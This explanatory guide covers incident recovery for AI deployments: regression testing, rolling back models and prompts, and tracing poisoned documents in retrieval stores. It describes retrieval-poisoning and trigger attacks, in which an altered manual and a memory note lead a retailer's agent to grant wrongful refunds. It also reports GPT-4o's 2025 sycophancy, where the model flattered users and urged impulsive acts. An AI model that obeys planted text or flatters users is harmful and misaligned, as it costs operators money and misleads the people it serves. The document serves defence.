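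Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start for a test suite, and expects a regression suite to pass nearly every time. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course page, recommends turning each production incident into a permanent test. One pass per test is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds at a task 75 per cent of the time will usually pass a single trial but will pass three in a row only 42 per cent of the time.

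An average over the whole suite can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 25 of the retailer's 500 test conversations concern refunds, and the rollback causes 10 of those to fail. The pass rate on refunds drops by 40 percentage points, but the overall pass rate drops by only two. Muse and colleagues favour dividing a suite into "slices" of related cases and treating a drop in any slice as a failure. They built a tool that forms the slices automatically and first tests those most likely to have got worse. It found affected slices sooner than testing in random order did, but they tested it on agents that fix software bugs, so its value for customer support is unproven.

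Small slices need many repeated runs. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict to pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to tell. He calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs of each scenario, if the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 10 per cent risk of missing the drop. That figure fits an agent that succeeds about 90 per cent of the time before the drop, while one that starts at 60 per cent needs about twice as many runs.

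For 50 scenarios, that comes to 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj estimates would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on leading models. Yet his experiments, which included a customer-support scenario, took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents per run. An operator should estimate the cost for its own agent before deciding that thorough testing is too expensive. It can also reduce the number of runs by checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, under a rule set in advance. This cut the number of runs by 78 per cent in Bhardwaj's experiments.

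### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the retailer runs *n* tests after the repair and sees no failures. Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

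Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the *rule of three*. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1 per cent.

The rule is common in medicine, where a small trial may have no cases of a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 0.99 per cent for 300 runs. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, a failure rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 20 bad ones. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. The retailer can't discard the failed run and repeat it to get a clean set.

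*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless, and asks how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to software tests. If the retailer's checks don't compare refunds with returns, a clean result can't show whether the fault that started the incident is present.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble future use. If the retailer gets its 300 runs by repeating ten prompts 30 times each, it tests those ten prompts well. But if a failure depends mainly on the wording, the sample size is effectively ten, and the exact limit is 26 per cent.

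An attacker breaks the assumption that future inputs will resemble the tests. The retailer might sample 300 ordinary conversations and correctly conclude that the agent fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such conversations. But if a planted note takes effect only when a customer mentions a certain phrase, the agent may fail every time the attacker uses it. Testing more ordinary conversations won't help much, because the attacker chooses the words deliberately.

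In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) go further than the rule of three. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad response, then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they sample more queries. From that trend they could forecast rare failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is useful for a model that behaves well in a small trial but badly once millions of people use it. However, the forecast extrapolates from sampled queries, so it offers little protection against an attacker who writes a new kind of query.

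After an attack, the retailer needs direct evidence that the cause is gone. Nelson and colleagues advise fixing the root cause and checking the restored system before putting it back into production. The retailer can search the restored stores for the known false text and confirm that the intruder can no longer access the supplier's folder. It should also have people try to repeat the attack with different wording, as CoSAI recommends.

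### Reopening to a small share of traffic

Tests never fully match what customers do, so the last check uses real traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a small share of requests, called the *canary*, to a changed system for a limited time and comparing the results with those from the remaining requests. If a faulty version fails on 20 per cent of requests but receives 5 per cent of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1 per cent.

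The retailer could have staff handle a similar set of refund requests and compare their decisions with the repaired system's. It can't use the poisoned agent for comparison. Last week's results would be simpler to use, but Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky, and a sale or a delivery strike could change the number of refunds in the meantime.

A canary is slow to reveal rare faults. If the retailer has 2,000 conversations a day and sends 5 per cent of them to the canary, the canary handles 100. If one in ten of those concerns a refund, it will take 30 days to see 300 refund conversations. The usual measurements, such as error codes and response times, won't reveal a wrongly granted refund, because it looks like a successful request. The retailer has to count refunds with no matching return, and some of those will become clear only after the return deadline has passed. Until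 then, staff should approve each refund before it is paid.

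## Reverting a model, prompt or setting that has made the system worse

An intruder caused the refund incident, but a deliberate change by the operator or provider can also make a deployment worse. A *regression* is a change that makes a system worse at something it used to do well. Switching the application back to the previous model fixes a regression only if the model was what changed.

The same model name can refer to different releases, or to several models at once. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT's ordinary chats, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July release of the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published with the update, distinguishes the two by month. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models behind a *router*, a program that chooses which model handles each request.

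A rollback therefore needs to revert the whole configuration: the weights, the system prompt, settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers, the rules for what stays in the cache and the context, and the routing. Of the three incidents below, each described by the company responsible, only the first came from new weights.

### A model update: GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to an update of its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

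OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller timeline. Staff watched the early usage for two days and by Sunday were sure something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt as a containment measure, to reduce the worst of the behaviour until the slower rollback was complete. On Monday 28 April they began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

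The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated tests before release had generally looked good. An *A/B test*, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's, had also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results. It later called this the wrong decision. It started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the measurements look good. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had said little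 about this one.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake. An agent that grants every refund would probably get excellent ratings from customers.

### Three serving faults: Claude, August and September 2025

Answers can also get worse while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs in the servers and software that run its Claude models.

The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so users who were affected once were often affected again.

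On 25 August Anthropic introduced the second bug, a wrong setting on servers that use one type of chip. The model occasionally picked tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

A repair exposed the third bug. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for an error that sometimes discarded the most probable next token. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, believing the rewrite had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Without the workaround, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic rolled back the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but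 rolled back there too as a precaution, which seems right when the old code is known to work and going back is easy.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the decline looked random. Anthropic's benchmarks didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to faulty conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug.

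Anthropic has since added a check for out-of-place characters and developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service, because a laboratory test can't detect that live requests are going to the wrong machine.

### Three product changes: Claude Code, spring 2026

The third case concerns the application around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three separate changes.

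On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *reasoning effort*, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests had found that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

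A change made on 26 March was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. A bug made it discard the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had started. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

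On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no harm. When complaints continued, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop. They took the line out on 20 April.

The caching bug had passed human and automated code review and several rounds of tests. It occurred only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) reported that many staff were also using different builds from the public one. Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo was able to detect the decline from ordinary logs. She analysed 6,852 of her team's session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first.

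Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and has more staff use the public build. It also promised gradual rollouts and *soak periods* for changes that might trade away intelligence. During a soak period, a change stays in limited use for a while before wider release.

Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to call its models, was unaffected throughout. The retailer would have seen no decline if it called Claude directly through the API. It might have seen one if it had built its agent on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, even with the same model name in its settings.

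### Releasing a change so that it can be withdrawn

A safe release starts with *pinning*. The retailer's settings specify an exact release of the model rather than a general name that the provider can point at a newer one. The prompt, tool definitions and code also get version numbers, and the settings state the reasoning effort explicitly so that a new default has no effect. A single record lists all of these, and the log of every conversation includes that record's number. Pinning covers only what the provider lets a customer specify, which did not include the servers or the token-selection code that failed in August 2025.

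Next, the old and new configurations run side by side. At first, the new one receives copies of real requests and uses dummy tools, while customers see only the old one's answers. If the new one's answers are good enough, it takes over a small share of conversations, as in the canary release described earlier, then perhaps a quarter, then all of them. Each conversation stays with the configuration that started it.

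The retailer also has to choose a *trigger metric*, a measurement that causes traffic to return to the old configuration if it crosses a limit. The retailer should set that limit before the release, when nobody is attached to the result yet. While staff are still approving refunds, a good trigger might be the share of the agent's refund requests that they reject.

Some faults trigger such an alarm almost immediately. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that made requests fail and that OpenAI rolled back within an hour. Changes that lowered the quality of answers stayed in place much longer.

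| Change | Main symptom | Time until a fix or rollback began |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's faulty code, July 2025 | Failed requests | Under an hour |
| GPT-4o update | Flattery | 4 days |
| Claude Code prompt line | Slightly worse coding | 4 days |
| Claude's wrong chip setting | Stray words and characters | 8 days |
| Claude's token-selection code | Intermittently wrong tokens | At least 9 days |
| Claude Code caching bug | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
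| Claude's misrouted requests | Worse answers for some users | 30 days |
| Claude Code reasoning effort | Seemed less intelligent | 34 days |

The last row differs a little from the others because Anthropic knew about the change all along and took a month to decide it was a mistake. The other rows suggest watching for specific failures. Counting stray characters would have quickly revealed the problem with the chip setting, whereas a general satisfaction score might have supported keeping the sycophantic GPT-4o.

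The old configuration should stay running so that switching back only requires changing one value that directs traffic. This is quick, but it doesn't remove notes that the new configuration wrote to memory. If those notes were saved in a new format, the old code may be unable to read them. The operator should keep stored data readable by both versions until it is ready to give up the old one.

Changes are also best released one at a time. Anthropic released its prompt line on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse coding that week could reasonably have blamed the model. OpenAI's changes caused harm in combination, so each new change needs testing with everything already in use, not just on its own.

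### What going back costs

A rollback brings back the problem the change was meant to solve. Restoring high effort in Claude Code also restored the long waits, which many users evidently preferred to weaker answers. Some people will like the new version better, as GPT-4o's test users did, and they deserve an explanation when it disappears.

Reverting can also remove security fixes. Suppose the retailer responded to the blender incident by adding a check that rejects any refund without a matching return, and released it together with a new model and prompt. If the retailer reverts the whole release because the new model is rude, it also removes the check. It needs a list of fixes made since the restore point so it can reapply them to the older version and test the result.

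A prompt change written for one model can also make another perform worse. Anthropic wrote its length limit for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, but the 3 per cent drop appeared on the older Opus 4.6 as well. Anthropic now instructs that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model. The retailer should likewise revert a prompt and a model together, unless it has tested the old version of one with the new version of the other.

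A smaller reversal discards fewer useful changes. Anthropic could remove one line of a prompt because its engineers had tested the lines separately. OpenAI had combined several changes in a single set of weights, so it had to go back to the previous set.

### Corrections short of withdrawal

Providers have options besides leaving a model as it is or withdrawing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is an early catalogue of them. It covers catastrophic risks from the most capable models, whether from misuse or from a model's own behaviour, but an operator can adapt most of the list to ordinary failures.

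| Kind of correction | What a provider can do | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Switch the agent off for accounts that exploit it |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts or tool calls per hour | Cap the number of refunds per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the context, limit autonomy | Stop the agent from writing to memory |
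| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit tools | Allow product questions but no refunds |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, or cut its power | Send every customer to staff |

One reason to have milder corrections ready is that a company whose only tool is a shutdown may hesitate to use it, because a shutdown can break customers' applications and drive them to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many applications depended on either. They recommend that providers agree on fallback options with customers in advance and maintain a list of safety-critical customers who can keep access when others lose it. A year later, an article in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked detailed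 plans for incidents after release.

O'Brien and colleagues say that a provider withdrawing a flawed model may also withdraw an earlier one if it is unclear whether that model has the same flaw. This matters particularly to anyone who relies on an old version as a restore point.

### When only the provider can revert

An operator that rents its model can't repair the provider's servers, but it can detect changes in how the model performs. The retailer could run a few dozen cases from its regression suite every day. If the results get worse and the retailer has changed nothing, the provider is the likely cause.

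It should also record which model answered, where the provider reports this, as well as which model was requested. In August 2026 a ChatGPT subscriber posted a request record in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. The subscriber had asked for GPT-5.6 with extended reasoning and got GPT-5.5-mini, a lesser model, without notice. According to another user's second-hand account, *August 26 Update*, OpenAI acknowledged that a fault had misdirected about 3 per cent of turns in its Pro and Thinking modes, and said it had fixed the fault. Some substitutions may be deliberate. According to a reply in a third thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), apparently from OpenAI's staff, account activity can temporarily limit access to certain models even on a paid plan.

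Those reports concern ChatGPT, but operators who use OpenAI's API also had trouble in 2026. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status notice, records about ten and a half hours of incomplete or malformed answers in August, including through the API. On 27 October, OpenAI opened an investigation into its API under the heading *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) covers an earlier decline in GPT-5.5, in May, and shows about eight hours between the first notice and a mitigation, in which time a retailer could give customers a lot of bad advice.

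Providers sometimes make undisclosed changes. In June 2026, researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities, and the company backed away from the limits a day after the model's release (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

While it waits for the provider, the retailer can adjust what it controls, for example by raising the reasoning effort, shortening conversations, or switching off refunds. It can also report specific failed conversations, which gives the provider's engineers examples that privacy rules might otherwise keep from them.

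A retailer may also be able to reach the same model through another company. During Anthropic's 2025 incident, misrouted requests on Amazon's cloud service peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic, and the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. A retailer with a working Amazon account would probably have avoided most of the problems. But Anthropic was still rolling out the routing fix to Amazon's service when it published its postmortem, so using a second provider can also mean waiting longer for a repair.

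### When the older version is gone

Rollback is impossible if the provider has retired the version that worked, and notice periods can be short. In 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users 30 days' warning for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI is tuning product behavior while pruning older model choices* (2026). The retailer should put retirement dates in its calendar and test the replacement while the old model still runs. It should also save the old model's answers to its test conversations, since it can't produce them once the model is retired.

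If the retailer ran a model whose weights it had downloaded, nobody else could retire it, but the retailer would have to find and apply every fix itself. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their scheme because a developer can't enforce corrections on copies that others hold.

A model can also become unavailable without notice. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic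 couldn't block only certain users, a narrower correction of the kind O'Brien and colleagues describe, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The programmer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute that evening. His published log (Willison, 2026) shows a normal reply just before 9.58 p.m. Eastern time and, a minute later, a server error with advice to use Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept working. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, and Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access was global again. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, so a second route to the same model would not have helped them.

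A second model, ready to use, would have helped. The retailer would have needed to adapt its prompt to that model, run its test suite on it and check that it called the refund tool correctly. Sending it a small share of ordinary conversations all year would show whether it still works. In this case another Anthropic model was enough. A model from a different provider would also cover a failure of Anthropic's whole service, but it takes more work to maintain, and a small operator may do better to fall back on staff. An operator that followed the error message without having tested Opus 4.8 would have put an unknown configuration into service on a Friday night.

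Operators also needed to test the switch back to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model returned with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that had worried the government, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic's service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so an operator that switched back to Fable 5 on 1 July could have some of its requests answered by Opus 4.8 instead.

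## Removing poisoned documents from a retrieval store

Reverting the model would not have helped the retailer with its altered blender manual, because the false sentence was in the retrieval store.

A *poisoned document* is one that somebody has planted or altered so that an application will retrieve it and give the answer that person wants. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines poisoning as adding crafted documents to a store without changing the search program or the model. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) The definition should also cover edits to genuine documents, since the intruder poisoned the manual by editing it. According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), a poisoned document works only if it is relevant enough for the search to return it and persuasive enough to change the model's answer.

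A manual that is outdated or contains an honest mistake can also meet both conditions. Poisoning differs in intent, which the text may not reveal, so the retailer has to ask the supplier to identify who made the edit. If the supplier's own staff got the policy wrong, correcting the manual is enough. If an intruder changed it, the retailer should look for other altered files, keep the manual as evidence and expect another attempt.

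PoisonedRAG, a paper presented at USENIX Security in 2025, was an early demonstration that a few false passages can corrupt a retrieval system's answers. With five passages inserted per question, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Kumar and Sahaym note in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) that later attacks have needed only one. The stores in such experiments hold millions of passages, so nobody could find the false ones by reading them all.

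False facts are only one kind of poison. *RAGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against them but does not cover hidden instructions, large numbers of irrelevant passages that crowd out useful ones, or text that takes effect only when a question contains a trigger. A tool that finds one kind of poison may miss the others.

### The order of work

Suppose the retailer's accounts department notices the refunds on 24 March. Staff switch off the refund tool at once, then work through the store in this order:

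1. *Freeze ingestion.* They stop the nightly import, because it could bring back tonight whatever they remove today.
2. *Preserve a copy.* They save the index, the source files and the logs as they stand. CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including one of the index, before containment changes anything.
3. *Quarantine.* They keep the manual for investigators but exclude it from searches. If they don't yet know which document is at fault, they can exclude everything from the suspect supplier.
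4. *Trace.* They identify the passages behind the wrong answers, then check what else came from the same source.
5. *Delete.* They remove the confirmed poison from the live store, along with everything the application made from it.
6. *Rebuild.* They index clean originals again.
7. *Test.* They repeat the original question in several wordings and restart the import only when the answers are right.

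Restoring the whole store from an older copy could replace some of this work, at the cost of recent documents.

### What survives when the source file is gone

Deleting the manual from the shared folder leaves its chunks and their embeddings in the index, where searches can still find them. Because chunks overlap, the false sentence is probably in two of them. If the application caches answers to common questions, it may also keep giving out the false policy without searching the store. An overview of suppliers' returns policies that an LLM wrote in mid-March would contain the error under another title.

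If the retailer deletes only its own copies of the poisoned documents, the import will bring them back. The import uses a *connector*, a program that keeps the store in step with an outside source such as the supplier's folder. The connector imports any file that is in the folder but missing from the store. The supplier therefore has to restore the genuine text and shut the intruder out before the retailer restarts the import.

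Blocking the exact file gives little protection, because changing one comma is enough that the block no longer matches. Blocking the whole supplier is safer but stops genuine updates. A reasonable compromise is to have someone approve that supplier's files for a few weeks and search each new batch for passages close in meaning to the false sentence.

### From a wrong answer to a passage

RAGForensics traces poison from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed it for operators who can send questions to a model but can't inspect its weights. It works as follows:

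1. Search the store with the user's question and take the top passages, five in the experiments.
2. Show an LLM each passage with the question and the wrong answer, and ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer.
3. Set aside every passage that gets a yes, and search again without them.
4. Stop when five passages have got a no.

The retailer would start with the customer's question about the noisy blender and the agent's answer that no return was necessary. The first search might return two chunks of the altered manual, which the LLM flags, and three harmless passages. The second search returns the three harmless passages and two new ones, which the LLM does not flag, so the agent would now receive five clean passages.

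The prompt instructs the judging model to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is true. Without this instruction, a model with safety training might react to the text being false or harmful instead of assessing its influence.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three collections of questions, two of which came from real Google and Bing searches. They ran three attacks on each collection, with five poisoned passages per question, and gathered 50 wrong answers for each combination, or 450 in all. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the passages. In the worst combinations, RAGForensics missed 3.2 per cent of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the good ones. When the attacker knew how the system worked and wrote poisoned passages to deceive the judge, the highest miss rate rose only to 4.7 per cent.

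Each trace examines at least five good passages, so at the worst false-alarm rate an operator would lose about one good passage for every seven reports. The loss is small, but it is a good reason to quarantine flagged passages until a person has read them.

Some wrong answers come from the model itself. To identify these, Zhang and colleagues remove the flagged passages and ask the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that poison did not cause it. This check could mislead the retailer because its agent also has a memory. A search about the £180 coat would not return the blender manual, but the agent would grant the refund again because of the note in its memory. The retailer should run the trace on the 10 March conversation, when the agent read the manual.

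### Attacks that cause refusals

RAGForensics performs badly against poison that makes a model refuse to answer. Much the same team that developed it tested it against four such attacks in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). On two collections of questions, it missed between 54 and 87 per cent of the poisoned passages because instructions inside them misled the judging model. Across five collections, the attacks still succeeded on 55 to 97 per cent of the target questions after everything RAGForensics flagged was removed.

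RAGOrigin measures each passage's influence instead of asking a model to judge it. It ranks the stored passages by similarity to the question, gives them to the model five at a time, and checks whether each batch reproduces the reported answer. It stops when half the batches have failed to reproduce that answer. This lets it find poisoned passages ranked sixth or tenth, which would otherwise move up and affect answers once the top five were removed.

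Every passage in those batches then gets three scores:

- how similar it is to the question, according to the index
- how well a small helper model can predict the question from the passage
- how well the helper model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the passages into two groups. It treats the group with the higher average as poisoned.

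Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on 100 successful attacks for each of nine attack methods on each of five collections. It wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of good passages and missed fewer than 1 per cent of poisoned ones. After it removed the passages it had flagged, no attack succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight specialised processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees, so operators can afford to trace every credible report.

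RAGOrigin's last step divides passages into two groups, so it always produces a suspect group, even if the model made the mistake without any poisoned text. An operator therefore needs separate evidence of poisoning before deleting the passages RAGOrigin has flagged.

### Finding the sentence

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole passages, but a passage may be a page of correct instructions with one false sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which searches for the words responsible.

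RAGCharacter depends on a detailed log. For each answer, the application records the full prompt, the reply, which passages the search returned, which went into the prompt, and where each one began and ended. After a user reports a wrong answer, RAGCharacter blanks out part of the logged prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears.

As a shortcut, it first blanks out the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If this fails, it blanks out up to five passages one at a time and picks the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most. It does the same with up to five sentences in that passage, then with shorter phrases, and then repeatedly halves the best candidate. For the blender manual, it might end with the words "without returning anything".

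Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on questions from the Google and Bing collections, with five attacks and six models. They scored it from 0 to 1, penalising both missed poison and clean text wrongly marked. Average scores for the different attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on the Google questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on the Bing questions. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored far lower, but they were designed to mark whole passages. For a fairer comparison on four openly available models, Cui and Liu gave both of them an extra step that picks out a phrase. With that step, the two methods scored between 0.28 and 0.82, while RAGCharacter scored between 0.77 and 0.98.

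These scores cover only answers that matched planted text. On the Bing questions, 25 to 48 per cent of the answers from five of the six models matched no planted answer, so the method had nothing to trace. The sixth model, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer in at least 88 per cent of cases on each collection. A model that declines this often repeats fewer falsehoods, but poisoned documents can still stop it from helping customers.

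Cui and Liu also reran only the logged prompts, so their results don't show whether removing a phrase still works after the operator rebuilds the index and searches it again. For the retailer, deleting one sentence from the index would be a poor repair anyway, since the intruder may have changed other sentences and the next import could restore this one. It would be better to use the result to search every other document for the same claim, then replace the manual with the supplier's clean original.

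### What tracing assumes

All three tools need somebody to notice a bad answer and report it. The retailer can't count on its customers to do this, because few people complain about an unexpected refund, and its warning came from the accounts department instead. A daily list of refunds with no matching return would give the tracing tools a starting point much sooner.

Tracing also depends on an honest report of a wrong answer, which both *Who Taught the Lie?* and *Needle-in-RAG* assume. Suppose the agent correctly tells a customer that a kettle must be returned within 30 days, and a competitor reports the answer as wrong. RAGForensics tells its judge to ignore whether the answer is true, so it could flag every genuine passage that supports the policy. Staff should confirm that an answer is wrong before they trace it.

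RAGForensics also assumes that the attacker wanted the system to give a particular answer. It can't trace attacks that produce random errors, because the wrong answer shows too little about which passage caused it.

The accuracy figures may also be too favourable. Kumar and Sahaym found that the PoisonedRAG test passages share a feature that makes them easier to detect. At least eight of 21 published evaluations, including those of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, used poisoned passages with this feature. When Kumar and Sahaym removed it and changed nothing else, searches still returned 93 per cent of the passages, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19 to 76 per cent.

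The retests covered filters, which inspect passages before the model answers, but not the tracing tools. RAGForensics may be less affected, because its judge looks for a link to a known wrong answer. RAGOrigin seems more vulnerable, since two of its three scores depend on how well a passage fits the question. Until someone retests the tracing tools without the giveaway, operators should treat the published miss rates as the best case.

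### Poison aimed at questions nobody has asked

If the intruder also altered the manual for a toaster that no customer has asked about yet, none of these tools would find the altered manual, because there would be no wrong answer to report.

Provenance records, which give each document's source and date, offer the best chance of finding the poisoned documents. The retailer can compare the supplier's current files with a known-good copy and list every change since the intruder gained access, including changes no customer has seen. If 15 of the supplier's 200 manuals have changed, one person can read the changes in a morning. Without these records, the retailer would have to search the entire store.

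Staff can also ask the questions themselves, for instance about refunds for every product, and trace any odd answer to its source. This works poorly against passages that appear only when a question contains a particular trigger, because staff would have to guess the trigger.

Another approach is to check passages every time the application retrieves them. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which does this without needing a reported error. TRACE identifies the words in each passage that most influence the model's answer and looks for any that recur across several passages. It then repeats the check, treating those words as the expected answer.

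At a setting meant to favour detection, TRACE identified 95 to 100 per cent of poisoned sets of passages, compared with 85 to 99 per cent for RAGForensics on the same models. At a more balanced setting, TRACE identified 88 per cent and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of clean sets. The false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent on 17 sets in which at least three legitimate passages supported the same answer. Such sets would be common for a retailer whose manuals all repeat one returns policy.

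TRACE might also miss the blender manual, because in these tests it required a phrase to recur in at least three passages, and the false sentence is probably in only two chunks. It also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a retailer with a rented model would have to run a second, openly available model for the check. Chen and colleagues describe TRACE as a first-stage screen.

### The Poison-RAG playbook

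CoSAI's framework includes a *playbook* (a prepared sequence of steps) called "Poison-RAG Detection and Response". It covers poisoned tags, the labels attached to items in a store, but most of it also applies to documents.

| Playbook step | Applied to the retailer's documents | How it compares with the research |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor new tags for suspicious patterns | Screen each nightly import | Weakly supported; a filter can fail when the poison lacks a familiar giveaway |
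| Quarantine the item | Exclude the manual from searches | Well supported, because tracing tools flag some good passages |
| Alert the team responsible | Tell whoever manages supplier documents | Outside the experiments |
| Review by hand, then remove, revise or approve | Compare the manual with the supplier's original | Tracing can narrow this to a few passages or a phrase |
| Rebuild the index with new embeddings | Index the clean manual | Goes further than *Needle-in-RAG*, which tests no rebuilt index |
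| Log the incident and flag it for long-term monitoring | Watch this supplier's later imports | Useful against poison that nobody has triggered yet |

The playbook's main weakness is that it begins with an automatic detector and stops if the detector finds nothing. It has no procedure for handling a wrong answer that a customer or accountant has noticed, which is where RAGForensics and RAGOrigin begin. An operator should add one and run a trace before the manual review.

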